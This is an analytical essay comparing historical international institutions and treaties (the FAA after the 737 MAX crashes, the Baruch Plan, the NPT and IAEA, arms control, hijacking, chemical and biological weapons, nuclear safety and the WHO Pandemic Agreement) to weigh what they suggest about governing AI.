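Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board. Both times, software that Boeing had added to the flight controls responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft but had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. It let the model keep flying after the first crash and grounded it after the second, later than several other authorities did.

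In 2018 the FAA was 60 years old and easily passed the ten-year test for a lasting reform. It still had the legal power to reject an unsafe design, but it had become less independent in using that power. A survey of existing agencies would not have shown this change.

The accident rate would not have revealed it either. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so two crashes in about two years add less than a tenth of an accident per million flights. This model's own accident rate was far worse than the industry's. A low overall rate shows that the aircraft now in service are mostly safe, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the regulator is checking the next design.

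Parts of the system also worked after the crashes. Investigators identified the faulty software, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Congress tightened the certification law in 2020. Whether the case counts as a failure or a recovery depends on whether the account ends in 2019 or 2020. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA would probably also depend on developers' expertise, and Amodei's proposal relies on third parties to run the tests. The main lesson for such a regulator is that if it delegates testing, it needs enough experts of its own to notice when the tests are poor.

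### The plan of 1946

People draw very different lessons from the Baruch Plan, the best-known failure in nuclear arms control. It began as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the mines, refineries and plants that produced the material for bombs.

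The authority would spread its facilities among countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" material, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a weapon. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to represent the United States, made the plan tougher on the Soviet Union and friendlier to private business. Companies would do the mining and refining. No country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation, and the punishment might include atomic attack. Soviet resources would be surveyed before the United States gave up anything comparable.

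Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. All states would destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

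The two sides disagreed mainly about the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, observed at the time that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch's plan called for the Soviet Union to disclose both at the start. The United States could then have left the agreement with the information and kept its bombs, an option that Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their advantage first.

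In December 1946, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to stop it. The vote makes American support for international control look stronger than it was. By the middle of that year, about when Baruch gave his speech, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Moscow was also interested in propaganda and in what it could learn about the American programme.

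### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb and thought the Soviet Union was years from building one. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and American policy was muddled.

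Monitoring also had to be thorough enough to reassure the United States but limited enough not to endanger the Soviet Union, a problem that better drafting could not have solved. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have met both conditions in 1946.

Later treaties show that inspections can become acceptable as the balance between countries changes. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. By then, both had large arsenals that an inspection was unlikely to put at serious risk. A rule for inspecting AI laboratories might likewise become acceptable only once two countries are level, though nobody knows whether AI will produce such a balance.

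*Cold War to Code War*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the plan looked unfair to Moscow. Both explanations are plausible. But if Stalin would have rejected any plan, one that was fairer or asked countries to give up less sovereignty would have failed too. The case therefore cannot show how much either change would help an AI treaty.

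Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The testimony is useful, but it came long after the event, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

They list the changes that might have led to a different result:

- a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position in the world
- fewer conflicts of interest between the two powers in Europe and Asia
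- equal nuclear and conventional strength
- leaders far more worried about a future arms race
- an American attack or threat that stopped the Soviet programme

None of these is something that a diplomat could have added to the text.

Since this is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe advise against using its outcome as the main evidence and instead study how officials made decisions. They find it amazing that the debate got as far as it did. But the history also shows that support for a radical plan may count for little when a government has to give something up.

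### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN's Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post about superintelligent AI. The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain tested its first in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, 22 years after Baruch's speech, and took effect in March 1970. By then, the number of nuclear-armed states had grown from one to at least five.

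Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first bombs were built, credits the failed plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards. In a chapter that AI Safety Fundamentals excerpts, Rosenthal and Stern trace one idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a system of inspections that gives early warning of diversion, to the rules that the IAEA now applies. A proposed institution can therefore have some effect even if it is never created, although in this case the effect came much too late to prevent the early arms race.

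The IAEA itself acquired its present powers over 40 years.

| Year | What changed | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The agency opened | Sites that no agreement placed under inspection |
| 1961 | It adopted its first set of safeguards rules, for research reactors and small power reactors | Larger plants, and countries that had made no agreement |
| 1968 | The NPT required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material | The nuclear powers' weapons programmes, countries outside the treaty and, in practice, most hidden sites |
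| 1997 | A model protocol gave inspectors more information and wider access, including to sites a country had not declared | Countries that did not adopt the protocol |

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them. The new protocol followed six years later. This is a small example of reform after a crisis, and an existing agency with trained staff probably made the reform easier.

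Belfield finds this slow growth encouraging, because an AI agency could also start with modest safeguards and add to them. But people who propose copying the IAEA have today's agency in mind. A new AI agency would more likely resemble the IAEA of 1961, and if it needed 40 years to catch up, the technology could have changed beyond recognition by then.

### What the NPT can take credit for

Rosenthal and Stern, like Vermeer, compare the number of nuclear-armed states with a forecast by Kennedy. They use one from 1960, when he worried that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Today nine countries have them, and according to AI Safety Fundamentals' editors, only three got them after the NPT took effect. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and three former Soviet republics gave up the ones they had inherited.

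These are impressive results, but Kennedy's forecast is a poor yardstick for the treaty. At the end of 1964, the year he named, five countries had tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty did not exist yet, so it cannot explain why the number was so far below 20. Either the forecast was too high, or countries had other reasons to hold back. (Kennedy spoke of capacity, which is easier to acquire than a tested weapon, so the two numbers don't match exactly.)

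Rosenthal and Stern describe several such reasons. Japan and NATO members could rely on American protection. Suppliers restricted exports of sensitive equipment, and governments threatened sanctions. Some programmes were ended by force, as when Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007. Rosenthal and Stern think the explanation may differ between countries. The NPT probably helped by giving governments a common rule and a way to check compliance, but the small number of nuclear powers does not show how much it helped.

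The record could also get worse. The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* reports that Poland, Japan and South Korea are considering their own nuclear weapons as American security guarantees lose credibility. If so, alliances may have prevented some of the proliferation that people credit the treaty with preventing.

### Has the IAEA succeeded or failed?

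Two writers on AI disagree about whether the IAEA has succeeded. In *IAEA AI model has already failed*, a 2023 commentary for the Hudson Institute, Watson wrote that if the warnings about AI are right and governments respond with an IAEA-style solution, "we're already doomed". Belfield replies that, by most assessments, the agency is "remarkably successful". He credits it with building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations.

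Belfield's appeal to most assessments is weaker than it sounds, because his source is the literature review by Maas and Villalobos, who say they did not always assess how effective their models were. He also notes that 178 countries belonged to the IAEA. The number was 182 in September 2026, up from 56 at the first General Conference, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA, Grossi give updates on Ukraine, Iran, North Korea*. Membership shows that governments accept the agency, but a country can join for the help the IAEA offers with cancer treatment or power stations.

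Belfield and Watson mostly measure different things. Belfield asks whether the agency does its assigned work, while Watson applies a much harder test: whether a similar agency could protect people from a danger as great as the one that AI researchers describe. Other writers use other measures.

| What counts as success | Writer | Verdict | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed safeguards, wider use of nuclear energy, monitoring | Belfield | Remarkably successful | Whether a determined state can still build a bomb |
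| No diversion of material under inspection | Stewart | The safeguards give confidence | Secret sites and countries outside the system |
| Punishment of violators | Wasil | Depends on the major powers | Violations that inspections deterred |
| Protection against a catastrophic danger | Watson | Already failed | How things would have gone without the agency |

The first and last verdicts can both be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten countries secretly try to build a bomb, and inspectors have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. On average they stop nine, which most people would call a success, but the chance that they stop all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The agency is therefore excellent if a single failure is tolerable, but not nearly good enough if one would be a catastrophe.

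The dispute is therefore more about AI than about the IAEA. The IAEA did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and the world has survived it. People who expect AI disasters to be serious but limited might welcome an AI agency with a similar record, while people who think one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone cannot accept one.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, suggests a position in between. The agency cannot punish violators itself, and he expects decades of fairly good compliance with any agreement, along with periods of friction. He argues that this might be enough for AI, because the aim would be to gain time for research on controlling advanced systems rather than to stop them permanently. On this view, an agreement that collapses after 30 years could be a success if researchers finish the work in 20.

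### Treaties that expired

The treaties limiting American and Soviet, later Russian, weapons have a weaker record than the NPT. ControlAI acknowledges that the SALT agreements of the 1970s capped some weapons without fully succeeding in reducing existing arsenals, but credits them with preparing the way for real reductions. The table lists six agreements signed between 1987 and 2010.

| Agreement | Signed | What happened |
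|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| START I | 1991 | In force until 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Never implemented; Russia withdrew in 2002 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Still not in force |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2002 | In force from 2003 to 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | Expired in February 2026 |

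Three of the six treaties, the INF Treaty and the two START treaties that took effect, lasted more than ten years. Two never took effect, and the other ran for eight years until New START replaced it. Half of the six therefore count as lasting reforms under the ten-year test, but none is in force today, so a reform can meet the test and still have ended by the time someone cites it.

New START is hard to classify even by that test. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for 15 years. But Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts that the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, nine years into the treaty, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. Both countries then had to rely largely on their own intelligence. The treaty passes if its main power was limiting warheads, but arguably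 not if inspection was just as important.

The test-ban treaty has never taken effect because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and any one of them can block it indefinitely. The negotiators had a good reason for this rule, since a ban without the countries most able to test would achieve less. An AI treaty that needed every leading AI country to ratify it could be blocked in the same way.

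The benefits of a treaty may last after it ends. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed an entire class of land-based missiles, and rebuilding such forces takes time and money. An AI treaty might not have the same lasting effect, because a company that stopped training a model to comply could start again as soon as the treaty ended, with better chips than before.

### The position in late 2026

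Russia offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but received no answer, according to Moscow's account in VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China is reluctant to join because its arsenal is much smaller.

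In September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that arms control talks between the US and Russia should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In October he called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous. France has announced that it will enlarge its nuclear arsenal and stop publishing the arsenal's size.

The presidents of the three largest nuclear powers then met in Shenzhen in November. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reports for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The declaration may lead to a new treaty, but it does not itself limit any country's warheads.

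### Three verdicts on the same history

These events allow an author to reach quite different conclusions about nuclear arms control by choosing when to stop.

| Year of writing | What the author could cite | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Governments had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the United States was building more | Failure |
| 1991 | The NPT was 21 years old, the INF Treaty had removed a class of missiles, and the two superpowers had just signed START I | Success |
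| 2026 | The NPT and the IAEA still operate, but nine countries have nuclear weapons, the test ban is not in force and New START has expired | Mixed |

Someone who concluded in 1950 that rival powers would never accept nuclear inspections would have been wrong, as would an author in 1991 who expected the arms limits to last. An author in 1991 could also have written either a success story or a failure story, depending on which events they chose. It was the best year for treaties between the superpowers, but the discoveries in Iraq made it one of the worst for the reputation of inspections.

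A judgment made in 2026 isn't final either. If the three powers sign a treaty in 2028, New START's expiry may look like a short gap in arms control, and if several more countries build weapons, the NPT may seem only to have delayed proliferation. The claim that cooperation prevented nuclear war is also provisional. Wasil quotes a group of Chinese and Western scientists who claimed that coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. That may be true, but deterrence and luck could have produced the same outcome.

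A fairer assessment would cover the whole period rather than one date. From December 1994, when START I took effect, until February 2026, at least one treaty always limited American and Russian strategic weapons. That is about 31 of the 80 years since the Baruch Plan, not counting the earlier SALT limits. Almost all of those years came after both countries had built thousands of weapons. A similar record for AI might be acceptable if the dangerous period comes late and is short, but it would be little help if the greatest danger comes in the first few decades.

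## Crises that left no lasting institution, and similar ones that did

A list of famous institutions leaves out the crises after which governments reached no agreement, or reached one that failed. Some of these crises closely resemble others that had better outcomes. After a gunman killed the king of Yugoslavia in 1934, governments negotiated a treaty on terrorism that never took effect. A wave of hijackings in the late 1960s led to a treaty that took effect ten months after governments signed it.

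Five explanations for such differences come up repeatedly:

- somebody had a proposal ready before the crisis
- governments agreed on what had caused it
- the most powerful states wanted the reform
- the affected industry supported it
- inspectors or other states could check compliance

The cases below are well documented and were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how often reform fails. But comparing a success with a similar failure can show that an explanation is wrong, for instance if the supposed cause of the success was also present in the failure.

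### Problems without a treaty

The earliest failures happen before governments have agreed on any text. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) proposed studying these failures systematically. They criticized research on regimes, the sets of rules that states agree on for a particular problem, for having no control group. Scholars mostly looked for what successful treaties had in common. For example, some concluded that networks of scientific experts were critical to environmental treaties, but experts have also been active in efforts to protect coral reefs, which have no treaty.

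Under one working definition, a nonregime is a cross-border policy problem on which states have no multilateral agreement. At least three countries must already have a national policy on the problem, because otherwise there is no particular reason to expect an international one. An ineffective treaty still counts as a regime.

This definition would let in many trivial cases, so Dimitrov and colleagues include a nonregime only if states could all gain from an agreement and at least one other condition favours it, such as pressure from campaigners or the backing of the leading power. They took the idea from the political scientists Mahoney and Goertz, who argued that a case counts as a failure only if success was possible.

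Excluding hopeless cases makes sense when studying causes, but it can inflate a base rate. Suppose 10 of 50 crises led to a treaty, and a researcher removes 25 of the failures as hopeless. The success rate rises from 20% to 40%. Some cases, perhaps including the Baruch Plan, look hopeless only in hindsight. The 20% rate is the relevant one for someone who cannot yet tell whether a new crisis is hopeless.

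Dimitrov and colleagues sort nonregimes into three types. In Type A, nobody seriously tries to reach a treaty. In Type B, negotiations stall, and in Type C, governments give up on them. The table shows their six illustrative cases as they stood in 2007.

| Problem | Type | What favoured a treaty | Suggested obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition policy | B | Firms face different merger rules in each country | American and European law have different aims |
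| Information privacy | B, perhaps turning into C | Growing online trade | American and European ideas of privacy differ |
| Deforestation | B | Wide public concern | American and Brazilian opposition, uneven costs, little evidence of cross-border harm |
| Coral reefs | A | Support from scientists and some businesses, no organised opposition | Little evidence of cross-border harm |
| Tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons | B | Demand from states without nuclear weapons | Those states had little to offer or threaten |
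| Small arms | B | Heavy casualties in local wars | Export industries, and the use of arms transfers in foreign policy |

The absence of a coral reef treaty is hard to explain by a lack of support from powerful states or a lack of business interest, two of the usual explanations. The United States, Japan, France and Australia all backed international work on reefs, and tourism businesses and drug companies had an interest in protecting them, but governments never began negotiating a treaty. However, these four governments supported an informal network and wanted to keep it informal, so this is not a case of powerful states wanting a treaty and failing to get one.

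Only the case of tactical nuclear weapons began with an obvious crisis. After the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet military might lose control of these weapons. President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral cuts the next month, and Mikhail Gorbachev followed, dropping Russian plans to put the subject on the agenda for formal talks. Both governments acted quickly, but the cuts were not legally binding, neither government declared how many weapons it had, and there were no inspections. A quick response to a crisis can therefore remove the pressure for a lasting rule.

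A new institution can also be a failure, even though a count of new organisations would score it as a success. When governments set up the United Nations Forum on Forests in 2000, both opponents and supporters of a forest treaty wanted it to be weak. Opponents did not want the forum to interfere with them, and supporters thought a fruitless forum would demonstrate the need for a treaty.

Nonregimes can also end. The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms as well as larger weapons, took effect in 2014, seven years after the study. Dimitrov and colleagues called their explanations tentative. Because all six of their cases were failures, they recommended comparing nonregimes with similar problems that did get a treaty.

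### Terrorism in 1937 and hijacking in 1970

King Alexander I of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, died in an attack in Marseille on 9 October 1934. Italy refused to extradite the men accused of involvement because it considered the offences political, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, set up a committee of experts, and in 1937 a conference in Geneva adopted the *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism*. Twenty-four states signed it, but only British India ratified it. No state ratified a companion treaty to create an international criminal court.

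States agreed on the hijacking treaty much more easily. There were 67 hijackings between 1930 and 1967, 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. In September 1968 ICAO's Assembly asked for action as soon as possible. Lawyers drafted a convention the next year, and 77 states met to complete it in The Hague in December 1970. It took effect on 14 October 1971. A state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. A legal commentary, *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (2009), says states have seldom reacted so quickly to an international offence.

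Both efforts had earlier work to build on, so preparation does not distinguish the two cases very well. ICAO's *Legal Instruments related to Aviation Security* recounts that the organisation had been working on crimes aboard aircraft since 1953 and had completed an earlier convention in Tokyo in 1963. The League's experts could draw on lawyers' discussions of terrorism at international conferences since the 1920s, and on many extradition treaties that already refused to treat an attempt on a head of state's life as a political offence.

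Agreement on the problem is a better explanation. The 1937 convention tried to define terrorism in general as criminal acts against a state that were meant to create terror. The legal scholar Ben Saul found that this attempt foreshadowed many of the disputes that troubled later ones, according to an abstract in Legal History Blog's *Saul on The Legal Response of the League of Nations to Terrorism* (2011). The Hague Convention avoided the argument by covering only hijacking, whatever the hijacker's motive.

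Powerful states were also more united in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the first 15 countries to accept the Hague Convention. In 1937 the United States was outside the League, Britain declined to sign the League's convention, and within a month Italy announced that it was leaving the League.

The Second World War makes the comparison harder because it began less than 22 months after the Geneva conference. Of the seven aviation security treaties for which ICAO gives dates of signature and entry into force, only two, including the Hague Convention, took effect within 22 months. The median was about six years and three months, and at that pace the terrorism convention would have taken effect in early 1944. The war may therefore have stopped a treaty that would otherwise have come into force, although governments did not revive it afterwards.

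The failed 1973 Rome conference on hijacking is a closer match for the Hague Convention than the League's treaty is. Pilots and the American government complained that some states still let hijackers go unpunished. In June 1972, the international pilots' federation called for a worldwide 24-hour stoppage, and the United States pressed for a new convention that would impose sanctions on these states. A drafting group met 21 times in Washington that September without reaching agreement, and the diplomatic conference in Rome also achieved nothing effective.

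Here the danger, the organisation and many of the governments were the same as in 1970. The main difference was that the Hague Convention set rules for how states should deal with hijackers, while the proposed convention would have punished the states themselves. Pilots and the United States supported both treaties, but their support was not enough for the more demanding one. In 1978, seven large economies declared that they would cut air links with countries that sheltered hijackers, a step that required far fewer governments to agree.

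It is uncertain how much the Hague Convention reduced hijackings. ICAO credits its own and its members' actions with a considerable fall in hijackings during 1971. But it also says that after the failure in Rome, states had to rely on tougher airport rules and bilateral deals to bring the number down. The United States began screening all airline passengers in 1973, so the treaty can account for only part of the decline.

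### The International Relief Union

An earthquake destroyed much of Messina in Sicily in December 1908 and killed tens of thousands of people. Giovanni Ciraolo, an Italian senator who led his country's Red Cross, later proposed a form of mutual insurance in which states would contribute regularly to a fund for disaster victims anywhere. Governments had weakened the plan considerably by the time they adopted a convention for the International Relief Union in July 1927. Members made a small initial payment, and further contributions were voluntary. The union opened after the convention took effect in December 1932.

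The International Relief Union gave modest help after earthquakes in India in 1934 and 1935 and did little relief work after that. UNESCO took over its remaining assets and responsibilities in 1968.

The union formally lasted 36 years and so passed the ten-year test, but for most of that time it was in the state Gray calls inertia. Her essay *Life, Death, Inertia, Change*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs*, treats inertia as one possible response to a crisis, alongside life, death and change.

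Counting every inert organisation as dead would not solve the problem, because some may later recover. Gray also argues in her essay that the setbacks of today's organisations look less unusual when compared with this wider range of outcomes. In her policy brief, she warns that vague talk of crisis can lead policymakers to prescribe the wrong solution. The relief union needed money and political support much more than a new charter.

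In 1970, an earthquake in Peru and a cyclone in what is now Bangladesh killed several hundred thousand people. In December 1971, the UN General Assembly created the office of a Disaster Relief Coordinator, which was a partial success. The office was often short of money and authority, but it operated for 20 years, and the UN's present humanitarian office inherited its work.

The likeliest reasons for the difference are that the UN could set up an office by resolution, without waiting for each state to ratify a treaty, and that it already had staff and a budget. Agreement on the cause can hardly explain it, since nobody blamed a government for either the earthquakes or the cyclone. Nor can verification, because a fund has a record of who has paid. But the two cases also differ in the number of independent states, the speed of communications and the time between disaster and decision. A world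 war came between the Messina earthquake and the convention, so it is doubtful that the earthquake was still the reason for the convention.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors. In the early 1990s, evidence of secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes gave governments a good reason to add them. Negotiators began work on a verification protocol in 1995 and had a nearly complete text by the spring of 2001, but the United States rejected it that July.

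Between September and November 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. This frightening event and a finished draft were not enough to secure the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the other governments had to suspend the meeting. They never completed the protocol.

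A crisis helps a ready-made proposal only if people can see how the proposal would have prevented it, and the 2001 anthrax letters may not have met that condition. They came from inside the United States, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an American military laboratory. A treaty that let foreign inspectors look for state weapons programmes would not obviously have prevented such an attack.

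The Chemical Weapons Convention did produce a lasting institution. Governments had been negotiating it in Geneva for years when Iraq used poison gas against Iran and, in 1988, against Kurdish civilians in Halabja. They opened it for signature in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Both negotiations thus had a draft before or during the relevant crisis, but four of the other conditions differed:

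- **Great powers.** The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and the end of the Cold War made a wider ban easier. In 2001 the United States opposed the biological protocol.
- **Industry.** Chemical companies helped to design and test inspections. American drug companies worried that inspectors would expose trade secrets.
- **Verification.** Armies need chemical weapons in large quantities, which require recognisable ingredients and storage. A laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample with equipment that also makes vaccines.
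- **Agreement on the problem.** Most negotiators thought that biological inspections would deter cheating, while the American government thought they would miss it.

Since these conditions changed together, comparing the two cases cannot establish which condition mattered. The conditions probably also affected one another. If inspections are unlikely to find violations, companies have less reason to accept the intrusion and a powerful state has less reason to accept the treaty. Difficult verification could then be the underlying cause that led to opposition from industry and Washington. But a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can demand a standard of verification that nothing would meet.

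The CWC shows that governments sometimes accept burdensome rules, contrary to one cynical reading of these cases. Its members had to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons and admit inspectors to private factories, though this was still easier than giving up weapons they expected to need.

### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted a convention that requires states to notify others promptly of an accident that may release radioactivity across a border. It took effect that October and is still in force.

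After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new nuclear plants to be designed to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and required operators to use those aims to guide improvements to existing plants. At a diplomatic conference in February 2015, governments could not agree on the amendment, which the United States and Russia opposed. The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but has no legal force.

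Preparation helped in 1986. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in early 1985, so negotiators could turn existing text into a treaty. The Swiss proposal came more than two years after Fukushima, when public attention had faded.

Agreement on the cause probably did not decide the outcome. Most experts accepted that a tsunami had cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima and that the plant was poorly prepared for it, but governments disagreed about whether this justified a new legal duty covering reactors elsewhere. Upgrading an old reactor can cost a great deal, whereas notifying a neighbour of an accident costs almost nothing. Neighbours can also detect the radiation, so they will usually find out if a government fails to notify them.

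Chernobyl itself allows a fairer comparison, because the same accident led to both kinds of measure. States adopted the notification convention in five months but took eight years to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on national reports and review by other members. Most of the governments were the same, and the preparation was similar. Here too, states first agreed on the measure that demanded less of domestic industry.

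The amendment was not adopted in 2015, but some of its intended effect may have been achieved in other ways that a count of treaties would not show. Regulators in many countries had ordered checks and upgrades soon after Fukushima, without waiting for a treaty, and the declaration gave governments a standard they could ask each other about in later reviews.

### The pandemic agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. This was a little over five years after COVID-19 began to spread. As of November 2026, the agreement is not in force, and no state has been able to sign it.

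Governments reached agreement by postponing the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). The annex would settle how quickly countries must share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return. According to PAHO's *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*, the Assembly must adopt the annex before states can sign and ratify the agreement, which takes effect after 60 ratifications.

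A draft of the Pandemic Agreement annex was due in May 2026. Negotiators missed the deadline, and all member states supported more talks, as Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports. Another round in November also ended without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

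The main dispute is between richer and poorer countries. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly. Rich countries then bought far more doses than they needed while poorer ones waited. Poorer countries now want a guarantee that they will receive the products developed from samples they share, and some want to restrict the genetic data to users who sign contracts with WHO. Richer countries care more about keeping the data easy to use so that research can move fast.

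Accounts of the September 2026 round differ. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) quotes Suerie Moon, a specialist in global health, who found the mood sombre and the way forward unclear. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, cites delegations who said the talks were calm and positions were converging, though without consensus. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for poorer countries and has reason to present slow bargaining as careful. But after more than a year, governments were still discussing basic questions about which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part.

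KBIA's headline wrongly calls the Pandemic Agreement "signed", so a researcher who relied on it would record the case as further along than it is. Even if governments meet the May 2027 target, ratification could take years. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months to come into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029 and could not pass a ten-year test before 2039.

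A worse disaster does not necessarily bring faster reform. SARS, caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, spread in 2003 and killed fewer than 800 people. In 2005 WHO's members adopted a major revision of the International Health Regulations, which require states to report serious outbreaks. The revision took effect in 2007 and remains the basis of the system. COVID-19 killed millions, but reform has so far been slower.

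WHO had been revising the International Health Regulations since 1995, so a draft existed before SARS, whereas no comparable treaty text existed before COVID-19. The United States, which accepted the 2005 regulations, left WHO in January 2026. Drug companies had little at stake in outbreak reporting but may have to give up some of their products under the Pandemic Agreement. As with the weapons treaties, the two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the outcomes.

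Governments also responded to COVID-19 by adopting amendments to the International Health Regulations in 2024, which took effect in September 2025. Such amendments apply to every member that does not reject them in time, whereas the Pandemic Agreement will apply only to states that ratify it. The amendments may have progressed further because they required less of states, but their legal route was also easier.

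### Testing the explanations

The table compares nine finished cases and the Pandemic Agreement. Many of the entries are rough judgements, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

| Case | Text ready before the crisis? | Agreement on the problem? | Main powers in favour? | Industry in favour? | Compliance easy to check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking convention, 1970 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In force |
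| Accident notification, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little affected | Yes | In force |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In force, with inspectors |
| Health Regulations, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little affected | Partly | In force |
| Relief union, 1927 | No | Yes | Weakly | Little affected | Yes | Inert, then closed |
| Terrorism convention, 1937 | Partly | No | Divided | Little affected | Mostly | Never in force |
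| Hijacking sanctions, 1973 | Partly | Partly | Divided | Yes | Mostly | No treaty |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Yes | No | United States opposed | Wary | Doubtful | Abandoned |
| Nuclear safety amendment, 2015 | No | Mostly | United States and Russia opposed | Wary | Partly | Declaration only |
| Pandemic Agreement | No | Partly | United States absent | Wary | Partly | Undecided |

A text was fully or partly ready in all four successes, but also in three of the five failures. Having one seems to speed up a reform that governments already want. A draft can do little when an important government does not want it, as happened with the biological protocol.

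The evidence on industry's position is similarly mixed. No industry fought any of the four successes, while pilots backed the hijacking sanctions and still lost, which suggests that avoiding industry's opposition may matter more than winning its support. Easy verification does not guarantee success either, since the relief union failed even though its members could easily see who had contributed.

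Support from the main powers matches the results best. It was present in all four successes and in none of the five failures. This is weaker evidence than the same match in a random sample, because these cases were chosen because people already knew how they ended. The entries in this column also depend partly on the endings. A researcher can easily infer that Washington and Moscow wanted a treaty because they later ratified it, but then "the great powers wanted it" only repeats that the treaty succeeded.

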